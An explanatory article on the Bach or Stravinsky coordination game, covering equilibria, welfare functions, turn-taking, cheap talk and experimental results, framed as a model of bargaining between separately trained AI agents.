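# Bach or Stravinsky: symmetric and asymmetric coordination games as tests of bargaining between AI agents

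## The game and the ideas needed to analyse it

Bach or Stravinsky is a two-player coordination game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Economists know it better as the Battle of the Sexes. It has long been a textbook example in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. AI researchers use it as a very simple model of bargaining, because both players gain from reaching an agreement but prefer different ones.

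### Two concerts

Suppose two friends want to spend an evening together, and one concert hall is playing Bach while another is playing Stravinsky. One friend prefers Bach and the other prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather hear the other's favourite together than their own favourite alone. A festival brochure essay, Philharmonie Luxembourg's *Bach or Stravinsky?* (2006), explains what follows. If each friend expects the other at the Bach concert, neither wants to change plans, and the same is true of the Stravinsky concert. Going to different concerts is not stable, because either friend would do better by joining the other. So there are two stable outcomes and, so far, no reason to expect one rather than the other.

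R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described the game in their 1957 book *Games and Decisions*, with a man who prefers a prize fight and a woman who prefers the ballet. Luzzati, Guarnieri and Rosa (2025), in *Expanding the educational message conveyed by the “Battle of the Sexes” game*, know of no earlier appearance and complain that textbooks rarely credit the inventors. Luce and Raiffa wanted to show how much messier the analysis becomes when a game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not be the other's loss. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann used the same pattern of payoffs, without the story of the couple, to explain a new kind of equilibrium. Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein's 1994 textbook replaced the fight and the ballet with Bach and Stravinsky, which removed the gender stereotype and kept the abbreviation BoS.

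### Payoffs, best responses and equilibria

A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome. The payoffs below come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), which studies bargaining between separately trained agents. Player 1 picks the row and player 2 picks the column, at the same time and without communicating. The first number in each cell is player 1's payoff.

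| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

This is the symmetric game: for every possible pair of payoffs, such as (3, 2), the reversed pair is possible too.

A *best response* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. Both players choosing Bach is a Nash equilibrium, since switching alone would cut player 1's payoff from 3 to 0 and player 2's from 2 to 0. Both choosing Stravinsky is another.

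An outcome is *Pareto-optimal* if no available alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Both matches are Pareto-optimal. Moving from Bach to Stravinsky gives player 2 one unit but takes one from player 1. A mismatch is not Pareto-optimal, because either match would be better for both players.

Players can also choose at random. A *mixed strategy* assigns a probability to each available choice, and each player draws from its own mixture independently of the other. The symmetric game has one mixed-strategy equilibrium. Player 1 is willing to randomise only if Bach and Stravinsky give it the same expected payoff; otherwise it would choose the better one. If player 2 chooses Bach with probability q, player 1 expects 3q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky. These are equal when q = 2/5, so player 2 must choose Stravinsky, its own favourite, with probability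 3/5. By the same calculation with the roles reversed, player 1 must choose Bach with probability 3/5.

In the mixed-strategy equilibrium, the players meet at Bach with probability 3/5 × 2/5 = 6/25 and at Stravinsky with probability 2/5 × 3/5 = 6/25. They therefore meet with probability 12/25, slightly less than half the time. Each player's expected payoff is 3 × 6/25 + 2 × 6/25 = 1.2, which is less than the 2 they would get if both went to the concert that player likes less.

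An expected payoff of 1.2 is also the most each player can guarantee itself, whatever the other does. If player 1 goes to Bach with probability p, it expects 3p when player 2 is at Bach and 2(1 − p) when player 2 is at Stravinsky. The smaller of these is largest when they are equal, at p = 2/5, where both are 1.2. Player 1 cannot guarantee more, because player 2 can hold it to 1.2 by going to Bach with probability 2/5.

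The cautious mixture, however, puts probability 2/5 on the player's favourite, while the equilibrium mixture puts 3/5 on it. If player 2 plays cautiously, it goes to Bach with probability 3/5, and player 1 does best to go to Bach every time, for an expected payoff of 1.8. Player 2 can reason in the same way about a cautious player 1 and go to Stravinsky every time. If both do so, both get nothing, which gives each a reason to play cautiously again.

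Players can coordinate by using a signal that both can see. In a *correlated equilibrium*, a concept Aumann introduced in 1974, the players follow a plan that ties their choices to a signal, and neither gains by deviating from the plan as long as the other follows it. For example, they can toss a coin in public and both choose Bach on heads and Stravinsky on tails. Luzzati and colleagues point out that Luce and Raiffa had already described this coin toss in 1957. If the players randomise independently instead, their choices will sometimes differ.

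### Why a mismatch is not a betrayal

Two other games make it easier to see what kind of problem this is. In pure coordination, the players care only about matching:

| Pure coordination | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two agents can still fail to coordinate, for instance if noise garbles a message. But neither has reason to resist the other's proposal, so a single word is normally enough for them to agree.

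In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player chooses whether to cooperate or to defect:

| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If player 2 cooperates, player 1 gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If player 2 defects, player 1 gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. In both cases, defecting raises a player's own payoff by one and lowers the other player's payoff by two. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. The essay from Philharmonie Luxembourg gives the example of two countries deciding whether to arm. Both arm, although both would be happiest if neither had weapons.

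Bach or Stravinsky contains no such temptation. If either player abandons a match, both lose their whole payoff. Stastny and colleagues make the same point about their repeated version of the game, where agents cannot gain from miscoordinating. When the two friends end up at different concerts, neither has cheated, and each may have gone where it expected or hoped to find the other. Punishment is the usual remedy for defection in repeated games, but here there is no obvious player to punish.

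Stubbornness can help a player, though. Luce and Raiffa observed that if the man announces that he is going to the fight, and the woman believes him, her best response is to go too. He benefits because she joins him. The danger is that she has committed just as firmly to the ballet, in which case both lose, even though either commitment would have worked well against a more flexible partner.

All this depends on the payoffs, which do not quite fit the original story. Luce and Raiffa gave each player −1 for any mismatch, so the man is as unhappy alone at the fight as he is alone at the ballet, even though he prefers fights. Luzzati and colleagues fix this by adding separate payoffs for company and for the event. Suppose the favourite event is worth 4 and the disliked event 0. If company is worth 5, a player gets 5 at the disliked event with the partner and only 4 at the favourite event alone,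 so both matches remain equilibria. If company is worth only 3, going to the favourite event is better whatever the partner does, and the two spend the evening apart. The claim that nobody gains from a mismatch can therefore hold without the zeros in the table, but only if both players prefer agreement to getting their own way without it.

Stastny and colleagues use the term *bargaining problem* for a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. Bach or Stravinsky is a bargaining problem, and its *disagreement point* is (0, 0), the payoffs the players receive when they fail to agree. Pure coordination is not a bargaining problem, because its players are indifferent between the two matches. Nor is a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because its only equilibrium is bad for both players. The distinction matters because much of the research on cooperation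 between learning agents has used relatives of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone can tell what cooperating means. Scholars of international relations, law and evolutionary game theory had criticised the same reliance on the Prisoner's Dilemma in their own fields long before.

### Repetition, and rules for choosing

Most bargaining partners meet more than once. In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every round, and each choice can depend on earlier rounds. To add up payoffs over time, theorists use a *discount factor* γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A payoff that arrives t rounds from now is multiplied by γ^t, so a more patient player has a γ closer to 1. With γ = 0.96, a payoff 25 rounds away keeps about 36 per cent of its value, and a payoff of 3 in every round has a discounted total of 3/(1 − 0.96) = 75. Multiplying that total by 1 − γ converts it back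 to an average of 3 per round.

Patience greatly enlarges the set of equilibria. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a working draft of March 2021, rely here on the folk theorems of game theory. If the discount factor is high enough, the players can sustain any average payoffs possible in the table, provided that each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the symmetric game, the possible averages fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 3). Each player can guarantee itself 1.2, so sufficiently patient players can sustain any point in the triangle that gives both at least that much.

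Some of these equilibria are clearly wasteful. In one, the players repeat a five-round cycle in which they go to Bach together twice, then to Stravinsky together twice, and then each goes alone to its own favourite. Each player averages 2 per round. Any departure from the cycle moves both players permanently to the mixed equilibrium, worth 1.2 per round. In the wasted fifth round, a player could gain 2 by joining the other, but it would then lose about 0.8 in every later round, a discounted total of roughly 19 at γ = 0.96. So neither player departs from the cycle, even though it wastes one round in five.

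No sensible pair would pick that cycle, but ruling out wasteful outcomes still leaves the whole upper edge of the triangle, from always Bach through every way of taking turns to always Stravinsky. Every point on that edge is Pareto-optimal, so any move along it helps one player at the other's expense. Because repetition makes more agreements possible, it also gives the players more to disagree about.

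Choosing among equilibria therefore requires a further principle, which a *welfare function* can express. Riché and Clifton, in *Towards cooperation in learning games*, describe it as a measure of the social value of a payoff profile, a list of each player's payoff. An agent that follows a welfare function aims for the equilibrium with the highest score, even if another equilibrium would give the agent a higher payoff.

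Stastny and colleagues treat two requirements on such functions as uncontroversial. The outcome with the highest score should be Pareto-optimal, and the function should be *impartial*, meaning that its score should not change when the players swap payoffs. A rule that counts player 1's payoff twice breaks the second requirement, because it gives (3, 2) a score of 8 and (2, 3) a score of 7. It favours Bach only because player 1 does. An impartial function must give both matches the same score. People who accept both requirements can still disagree about other games, for example over how much total payoff to give up for a more equal split.

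The game can be used to study a worry about AI systems that negotiate on behalf of a *principal*, the person or organisation that trains and deploys them. Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that separately train such systems and release them without first agreeing how they should settle conflicts. Each system is then committed to some way of dividing the gains. The working draft compares this to Thomas Schelling's example of a house sale, in which the buyer sends an agent with authority to pay at most $16,000. This tactic works very well unless the seller has already made a binding commitment to $19,000. The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin objected in 1996 that the couple in the one-shot game is rather odd, since normal couples talk before they go out. The objection has less force against two companies that never consult each other about training, although their agents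 may well be able to talk once they meet. Riché and Clifton warn that principals who each choose an equilibrium on their own may do badly. In this game, that can happen even when each has picked an outcome that both would have preferred to a mismatch.

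## What symmetry settles, and what it leaves open

In the symmetric game, neither player has a better claim than the other, so they can toss a coin, go to whichever concert it picks, and expect 2.5 each. Stastny and colleagues accept this solution, so they run their experiments on unequal games instead. But the solution also requires a signal that both players can see and principals who are willing to use it.

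### The case for a coin

Stastny and colleagues require only that every attainable pair of payoffs in a symmetric game also be attainable in reverse. They cite John Nash's theorem that every finite symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium, and infer that symmetric games have natural *focal points*. Schelling's term refers to an option that stands out enough for each player to expect the other to choose it.

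The definition is slightly too loose for Nash's theorem, which requires the players' positions to be interchangeable, not only their payoffs. Suppose player 1 can accept or refuse, and refusing gives both players nothing. Meanwhile, player 2 chooses whether acceptance will pay (3, 2) or (2, 3). The possible payoffs are the same three pairs as in Bach or Stravinsky, so this game is symmetric under the definition. But player 1 always does better by accepting, so player 2 picks (2, 3), and this is the only equilibrium.

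Bach or Stravinsky passes the stricter test because the payoff table stays the same if we exchange the players and swap the names of the concerts. As Crawford (1998) points out in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, the names make this hard to see, because "Bach" means getting its way for one player and giving in for the other. The symmetry is clearer if we say that each player can *insist* on its own favourite or *concede* the other's. Both then face the same problem, and in a symmetric equilibrium both insist with the same probability. The only such equilibrium is the mixed one, in which each insists three times in five and expects a payoff of 1.2. Symmetry therefore singles out an equilibrium that both players like less than going to either concert together.

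A public coin toss avoids this, since neither player gains by ignoring it, but the players must agree on what it means. If one takes heads to mean Bach and the other takes it to mean Stravinsky, they will choose differently every time. Agreeing on the meaning is much easier than agreeing on Bach or Stravinsky directly, because before the toss both readings are worth 2.5 to each player, so neither has a reason to object. Only a fair coin treats the players alike. A coin weighted 60 to 40 towards Bach would also be an equilibrium, but it would be worth 2.6 to player 1 and 2.4 to player 2.

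Stastny and colleagues go further and claim that *all* impartial welfare functions recommend the fair coin. That is too strong. Here are four impartial ways of scoring the options:

| Score | Always Bach (3, 2) | Always Stravinsky (2, 3) | Fair coin (2.5, 2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the payoffs | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Smaller payoff | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Product of the payoffs | 6 | 6 | 6.25 |
| Larger payoff | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |

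Few people would defend scoring only the larger payoff, although it meets both of the requirements that Stastny and colleagues call uncontroversial. The sum of the payoffs is a more serious counterexample, because many people do defend it, and it ranks the coin equal to either concert. Impartiality does guarantee that every such function ranks the two concerts equally. Ranking the coin above them requires a further premise about equality, namely that averaging two equally good pairs of payoffs gives something better than either.

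Even the smaller-payoff score favours the coin only because it uses expected payoffs. Whichever way the coin lands, one player gets 3 and the other gets 2. Someone who cares about the worse-off player's actual payoff would score the coin at 2, the same as either concert.

Indifference is a problem for agents trained separately. An agent that maximises the sum of payoffs has no reason to wait for a coin toss, and its training may leave it always choosing Bach while the other company's agent always chooses Stravinsky. Stastny and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a training method in which each agent takes account of how the other learns. They say it would fail to coordinate even in the symmetric game unless it were modified.

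They also acknowledge assuming that principals are reasonable enough to let a coin flip decide. They consider this a minimal assumption, since principals know that they risk failure if they insist on an equilibrium that no impartial welfare function would recommend. But always going to Bach ties for the highest sum of payoffs, so a company that insists on it can truthfully say that its agent maximises total welfare.

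### Taking turns

Agents that meet repeatedly can coordinate without a coin, because both can count rounds. If they go to Bach in odd rounds and to Stravinsky in even ones, each averages close to 2.5. With a discount factor of 0.96, player 1 averages (3 + 0.96 × 2)/1.96, or about 2.51, and player 2 averages (2 + 0.96 × 3)/1.96, or about 2.49. Player 1 does slightly better because its favourite comes first and later payoffs count for less. Over the whole game, this advantage is about half a point out of a discounted total of roughly 62. The advantage is larger when agents are less patient. At a discount factor of 0.5, the averages are 2.67 and 2.33.

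So the players can still disagree, and a disagreement over half a point can leave both with nothing. Suppose both agents alternate between the concerts, each starting with its own favourite. Although both are trying to share equally, they go to opposite concerts in the first round, swap in the second, and keep missing each other in every later round.

Luce and Raiffa suspected that players who could not talk would compete at first and then settle into alternation. Lau and Mui (2005), in *Using Turn Taking to Mitigate Conflict and Coordination Problems*, turn this guess into an exact strategy. Both players choose independently at random until they happen to match. After that, both switch concerts every round. The first match decides whose favourite comes first, so they don't have to negotiate the order. If either player later breaks the pattern, both permanently switch to the mixed equilibrium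 of the single-round game.

During the random phase, each player chooses how often to insist. A match on its favourite is now worth 2.51 and a match on the other concert 2.49, while a mismatch wastes a round and starts the random phase again. In equilibrium, insisting and conceding must be worth the same, so by Lau and Mui's formula each player insists with a probability of about 0.53, compared with 0.6 in a single-round game. The players have almost exactly an even chance of matching in each round, so on average they waste about one round before they start taking turns. The whole plan is worth about 2.40 per round to each player.

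That is twice the value of the mixed equilibrium, and the plan is just as symmetric and needs no shared coin. It does well because taking turns leaves the players much less to fight over. Lau and Mui show that longer turns undo some of the benefit. If each player got its favourite for ten rounds at a time, the one who went first would average 2.60 and the other 2.40, so both would insist more often in the random phase and take longer to match.

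The plan requires both agents to know what to do after a match. They could just as well take a first match as a precedent for returning to the same concert. *Learning to alternate* (Arifovic and Ledyard, 2025) reports that in laboratory experiments on the repeated game, pairs often either settle quickly on one concert or learn to alternate. Either habit works when both players share it, but if someone used to staying at one concert met someone used to alternating, they could match in the first round and miss each other in the second.

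*Repeated battle of the sexes*, a write-up of an informal exercise, suggests how many points people lose before they learn to coordinate. Its 26 players formed 13 pairs and played six rounds, believing that the game would end whenever a die showed a six. In each successful round, the player who got the better side earned 2 points and the other earned 1. Perfect alternation would have earned each player 9 points, which the best pair achieved. The mean was 5.42, and the worst pair finished with 1 and 2 points. In the first round, 58 per cent of players insisted on their preferred option. Lau and Mui's formula gives 55 per cent for these payoffs if the die sets the discount factor at 5/6, while the one-round equilibrium gives 67 per cent, but 26 players are too few to show which prediction is more accurate.

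Alternation also depends on a shared sense of timing. In *Taking Turns in Continuous Time*, Zhao (2021) compared people who chose in separate rounds with people who could switch at any moment. Those who played in rounds often switched turns every round. Continuous play has no rounds to mark whose turn it is, so Zhao also tested a continuous version that gave players a regular signal with no effect on their payoffs. The signal greatly improved coordination and alternation.

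People can also pass on the habit of taking turns. In a related game about sharing a common resource, Cason, Lau and Mui (2012) never paired the same two people for a second series of rounds. Players who had succeeded in taking turns with one partner taught it to the next.

### Talking first

Agents that meet only once cannot take turns, but they may be able to talk before they choose. Economists call such messages *cheap talk* when they don't directly affect the payoffs or bind the sender. Talking may not solve the problem, because if both players can speak, each can insist on the outcome it prefers.

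Joseph Farrell worked out how far this limits them, in a model that Crawford describes. The players simultaneously announce where they intend to go. If they name the same concert, they go there. If not, they announce again, and if they run out of rounds without agreeing, they play the mixed equilibrium. Farrell assumes that the players behave symmetrically throughout, since nothing distinguishes one from the other.

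With the payoffs of the symmetric game, one round of announcements raises each player's expected payoff from 1.2 to about 1.75, and the chance of a match from 48 to 70 per cent. Three rounds raise them to almost 2 and about 80 per cent. However many rounds are added, the expected payoff never rises above 2, which is what a player would get by conceding at the start, and one pair in five still fails to match. More talk helps so little because a player who has more chances to agree later has less reason to give way now. Each player names its own favourite with probability 0.69 when there is only one round, but with probability 0.96 in the first of three.

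Farrell's fallback is about as bad as what people do when they can't communicate. *Normative conflict and history dependence* cites experiments with the one-shot game in which as many as 60 per cent of pairs failed to coordinate. In *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989) tested whether messages help by having people play a one-shot symmetric game under four conditions: no messages, one message from one player, one round of messages from both, and three rounds from both. A message stated only which action the sender planned to take.

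Cooper and colleagues found that communication significantly increased the frequency of equilibrium play. It was most effective when only one player could send messages. There was more conflict when both players sent messages, but a single round still overcame some of the coordination problems, and three rounds did better than one, as Farrell's model predicts.

One-way communication works because it makes the players different. The speaker can name its favourite, and the listener, who cannot reply, does best to go along. As the economist Charness notes, which concert they attend then depends on which player gets to speak. If a fair coin chooses the speaker, each player expects 2.5 before the toss, so this works the same way as the public coin. If there is no rule for choosing the speaker, the players can also disagree about who speaks first. Two companies that let their agents send messages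 in both directions, with no rule about who starts, are using the version that was less effective in the experiment.

Later experiments partly agree. *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information* (Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2025) studied a version in which each player has private information about itself. Participants told the truth about themselves roughly 80 per cent of the time, whether one player or both could speak, but they earned more when only one could. *Communication and Coordination in a Two-Stage Game* (Bjedov) found that both one-way and two-way messages helped players resolve their conflict, and many of those players also took turns. Perhaps who speaks matters less when the listener can expect a turn later, though the two games also differ in other ways.

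### Labels and small differences in payoff

Players without a coin, a second round or a message can still try to coordinate using the names of the options. Schelling found that people who want the same thing are remarkably good at this. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008), Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich asked whether people can still do it when their interests conflict.

The researchers began by asking a hypothetical question in Chicago. Two people would each get $100 if both went to the Sears Tower or if both went to the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, 2012) reports that 90 per cent chose the Sears Tower, which gives two randomly paired people an 82 per cent chance of meeting. When the researchers raised player 2's payoff at the Sears Tower and player 1's payoff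 at the AT&T Building to $101, only about 60 per cent chose the Sears Tower, and the chance of meeting fell to 52 per cent.

The main experiment used real money and the plain labels X and Y, of which X stands out more. Each student played anonymously against a randomly chosen classmate, and a mismatch paid nothing, according to the instructions in Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich's web appendix. In the table, the first amount in each pair goes to player 1, and the last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen player 1 and player 2 match.

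| Both choose X | Both choose Y | Player 1 chose X | Player 2 chose X | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

The last three games are small versions of Bach or Stravinsky. Experimenters usually call them "asymmetric" because the two players earn different amounts when their choices match, but they are symmetric in Stastny and colleagues' sense because each pair of payoffs also occurs in reverse.

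A ten-cent difference in payoffs caused more coordination failures than a five-dollar difference, and for a different reason. When the difference was ten cents, most students in both roles conceded, with 78 per cent of those in player 1's position choosing X and 72 per cent of those in player 2's position choosing Y. They failed to coordinate because both made allowance for the other player, perhaps out of politeness. When the difference was a dollar or more, most students in both roles insisted on the option that favoured them.

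Crawford and colleagues explain the reversal with a *level-k* model, in which people choose the best response to an imagined naive partner, or to a partner who reasons that way. Suppose a student thinks the partner will insist with probability 0.52. Conceding is then worth 0.52 × $5, or $2.60. Insisting is worth 0.48 × $5.10, or about $2.45, when the payoffs differ by ten cents, and 0.48 × $6, or $2.88, when they differ by a dollar. So the student concedes in the first case and insists in the second, and a partner who reasons the same way makes the same choices.

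The students could have done better by ignoring the difference and choosing X. Before anyone knows which role they will have, a rule that both players choose X is as fair as a coin toss and guarantees a match. Once the roles are known, the rule is still an equilibrium, because a player who expects the other to choose X earns nothing by choosing Y. The students had not agreed on such a rule, nor were they offered a coin toss. But the results suggest that a visible signal is not enough by itself. Each player also has to expect the other to follow it when it favours only one of them.

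In *Stake Size and the Power of Focal Points in Coordination Games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether larger payoffs improve coordination, using 288 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student put one of two pieces of paper, marked A or B, into an envelope. When a match paid both players the same, the expected rate of coordination was 75 per cent for 50 pence, 72 per cent for £5 and 96 per cent for £15. When one player would get a fifth more than the other, the rate was about 50 per cent at every level, even with £15 and £18 at stake, which is about what random choice would produce.

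## Unequal payoffs and the fairness principles they separate

A fair coin suits the symmetric game because the two concerts are mirror images of each other. Stastny and colleagues also describe a version in which they are not:

| | Player 2: Bach | Player 2: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the asymmetric game, meeting at Bach gives the higher total payoff, 5 rather than 4, but player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. Meeting at Stravinsky gives each player 2. No pair of choices gives the reverse of the Bach payoffs, (1, 4), so the game is not symmetric.

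The game is otherwise little changed. Both matches are Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal, and player 1 still prefers Bach while player 2 prefers Stravinsky. A mixed equilibrium also remains. If player 2 goes to Bach with probability q, player 1 expects 4q from Bach and 2(1 − q) from Stravinsky, which are equal at q = 1/3. If player 1 goes to Bach with probability p, player 2 expects p from Bach and 2(1 − p) from Stravinsky, which are equal at p = 2/3. In this equilibrium, the players meet at each concert with probability 2/9, so they match with probability 4/9. Player 1 expects 4/3 and player 2 expects 2/3, which are also the most that each can guarantee itself.

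If the players meet repeatedly or see the same coin toss, they can mix the two matches in any proportion. When they spend a fraction t of their rounds at Bach and the rest at Stravinsky, player 1 averages 2 + 2t and player 2 averages 2 − t. As t rises from 0 to 1, the averages move along a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1). Every point on the line is Pareto-optimal and gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, so patient players can sustain any of them in equilibrium. For each round moved from Stravinsky to Bach, player 1 gains two points and player 2 loses one. The standard fairness principles disagree about how many rounds should be at Bach.

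### Four welfare functions

Stastny and colleagues list four welfare functions from bargaining theory. In the formulas below, V₁ and V₂ are the players' payoffs, and d₁ and d₂ are what they get if they fail to agree. Each player's *aspiration payoff*, a₁ or a₂, is the most it could get from any agreement that leaves the other no worse off than disagreement. The last column gives each function's best point on the line when the disagreement point is (0, 0).

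| Welfare function | Score to maximise | Best point |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | V₁ + V₂ | (4, 1) |
| Egalitarian | the smaller of V₁ − d₁ and V₂ − d₂ | (2, 2) |
| Nash | (V₁ − d₁) × (V₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | the smaller of (V₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) and (V₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂) | (3, 1.5) |

The *utilitarian* function adds up the payoffs. Their sum along the line is 4 + t, so the best plan is to go to Bach every time. The *egalitarian* function counts only the payoff of the player who gains less. On this line that is player 2, whose payoff of 2 − t is highest when the players never go to Bach.

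The *Nash* function multiplies the two gains. The product (2 + 2t)(2 − t) equals 4 + 2t − 2t², which peaks at 4.5 when t = 1/2, so the players should split their time equally between the concerts. As Stastny and colleagues note, tossing a fair coin gives the same expected payoffs.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed the fourth function in 1975. It compares each player's gain with the largest gain that player could get. Player 1 could gain at most 4 and player 2 at most 2, so at (3, 1.5) each gets three quarters of their maximum. Any other point on the line would give one of them a smaller fraction. The formula in the table follows Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. Stastny and colleagues write the function as the distance between two ratios, so in their version the lowest score is best.

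A reasonable person could defend any of these three answers. If one company trains its agent to follow the utilitarian function and another trains its agent to follow the egalitarian one, the two agents will favor different concerts.

The players can reach the compromise at (3, 1.5) only if they have a way to mix the two matches. In a single round without a shared coin, they can agree only on (4, 1) or (2, 2), and neither the Nash function nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky function favours one over the other. The Nash products, 4 × 1 and 2 × 2, are equal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky scores are also equal, because in each match one player gets its highest possible payoff and the other gets half of its own highest. Gaps in the set of possible agreements also weaken the theoretical case for the Nash function. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which applies the function to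 bargaining between humanity and an AI population, acknowledges that with such a gap, maximising the product is a modelling choice and no longer follows from Nash's axioms.

### The properties that tell them apart

Theorists usually argue for a welfare function by listing properties that a good one should have, such as selecting Pareto-optimal outcomes. All four functions do this, although the egalitarian one can tie a Pareto-optimal outcome with one that isn't. Suppose player 2 got half a point from a mismatch. The best egalitarian outcome would still be (2, 2), where the smaller gain is 1.5. But player 1 could discard half a point to produce (1.5, 2), where the smaller gain is also 1.5. Stastny and colleagues avoid such ties by restricting the function to Pareto-optimal outcomes.

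All four functions are also impartial in Kıbrıs's sense, which applies to whole bargaining problems. If the players exchange everything, including their aspirations and disagreement payoffs, the recommended payoffs must change places too. Swapping only the payoffs can change the Kalai-Smorodinsky score, because it measures each player against that player's own best payoff. In the asymmetric game, the score is 0.5 for (4, 1) but would be 0.25 for (1, 4).

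They differ on three other properties:

| | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling one player's payoffs makes no difference | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removing options that nobody chose makes no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nobody loses when the options improve | No | Yes | No | Partly |

Theorists call the second property *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Suppose the Bach hall closes one night in four, so the players can go there at most three quarters of the time. The agreement (3, 1.5) is still possible, and the Nash function still selects it. But player 1 can now get at most 3.5, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky function moves the agreement to (2.8, 1.6), where each player gets 80 per cent of its best payoff. Player 1 loses 0.2 even though the original agreement didn't require the hall on the nights it is now closed.

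Whether that is a defect depends on whether an option nobody takes can still strengthen a player's claim. *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) takes a middle position. It requires the outcome to stay the same only if the players' highest possible payoffs are equal to each other both before and after the change, so in other cases the outcome can respond to shifts in bargaining power.

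The Nash function violates the third property, *resource monotonicity*. If player 1's payoff at Bach rises from 4 to 8 and nothing else changes, the function selects (7, 1.17), so player 2 loses a third of a point because Bach has become more valuable to player 1. The utilitarian function can also violate the property. If player 2's payoff at Stravinsky rises from 2 to 3.5, the highest sum moves from Bach to Stravinsky, and player 1 drops from 4 to 2.

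Stastny and colleagues define resource monotonicity as the principle that raising a payoff should not make any agent worse off. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function violates this principle, although they say the function satisfies it. When player 1's payoff at Bach rises to 8, the function recommends (5.6, 1.4), so player 2's payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The function does satisfy a weaker property that Kıbrıs calls individual monotonicity, under which better options cannot hurt a player as long as the other player's aspiration stays the same. Only the egalitarian function satisfies resource monotonicity.

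Nash proved that his function is the only one that satisfies Pareto-optimality, symmetry, indifference to rescaling and independence of irrelevant alternatives, for problems in which the players can mix agreements freely. Kalai and Smorodinsky proved a parallel result for theirs, with individual monotonicity in place of independence. No function therefore has all of these properties, and the choice between the two functions depends on whether a person would rather give up independence or monotonicity. Stastny and colleagues add in their working draft that experiments on which welfare functions people prefer have been inconclusive.

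### What happens without an agreement

Three of the four functions depend on the disagreement point, and the asymmetric game has more than one candidate. If both agents insist on their favourites forever, they get (0, 0). If they fall back on the mixed equilibrium, they get (4/3, 2/3). A mismatch might also be worth something to one of them. Suppose player 1 can resell its ticket after a failed evening and so gets 1, while player 2 gets nothing. The three cases lead to these recommendations:

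| Disagreement point | Utilitarian | Egalitarian | Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (4, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| (4/3, 2/3) | (4, 1) | (2.44, 1.78) | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) |
| (1, 0) | (4, 1) | (2.67, 1.67) | (3.5, 1.25) | (3.14, 1.43) |

Moving the disagreement point to the mixed equilibrium changes only the egalitarian outcome. The egalitarian function equalises the players' gains over disagreement, and player 1's disagreement payoff is now 2/3 of a point higher than player 2's. Equal gains require 2 + 2t − 4/3 = 2 − t − 2/3, so t = 2/9. The players go to Bach in two rounds out of nine, and each gains about 1.11 points.

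The Nash answer does not change because (4/3, 2/3) lies on the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1.5). *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes the general principle that moving the disagreement point directly towards the agreement should not change the agreement. The Nash function always satisfies this principle. The Kalai-Smorodinsky function can violate it, because a new disagreement point can change the most each player could hope for, but here those aspirations are still 4 and 2, so its answer does not change either. In this game, two agents following either function therefore need not agree on whether a breakdown would lead to permanent mismatches or to random play. Two egalitarian agents would need to agree on this, because different assumptions would lead them to aim for different shares of Bach despite their shared principle.

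The ticket resale has a larger effect because it improves player 1's fallback but not player 2's. All three functions that use the disagreement point now give player 1 more, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky functions give different results for the first time. Therefore, a player gets better terms if it can make a breakdown in bargaining less harmful to itself or more harmful to the other player. *Human-AI Mutualism* accounts for this in its disagreement point by subtracting what each side would lose in a conflict from what it would have without an agreement.

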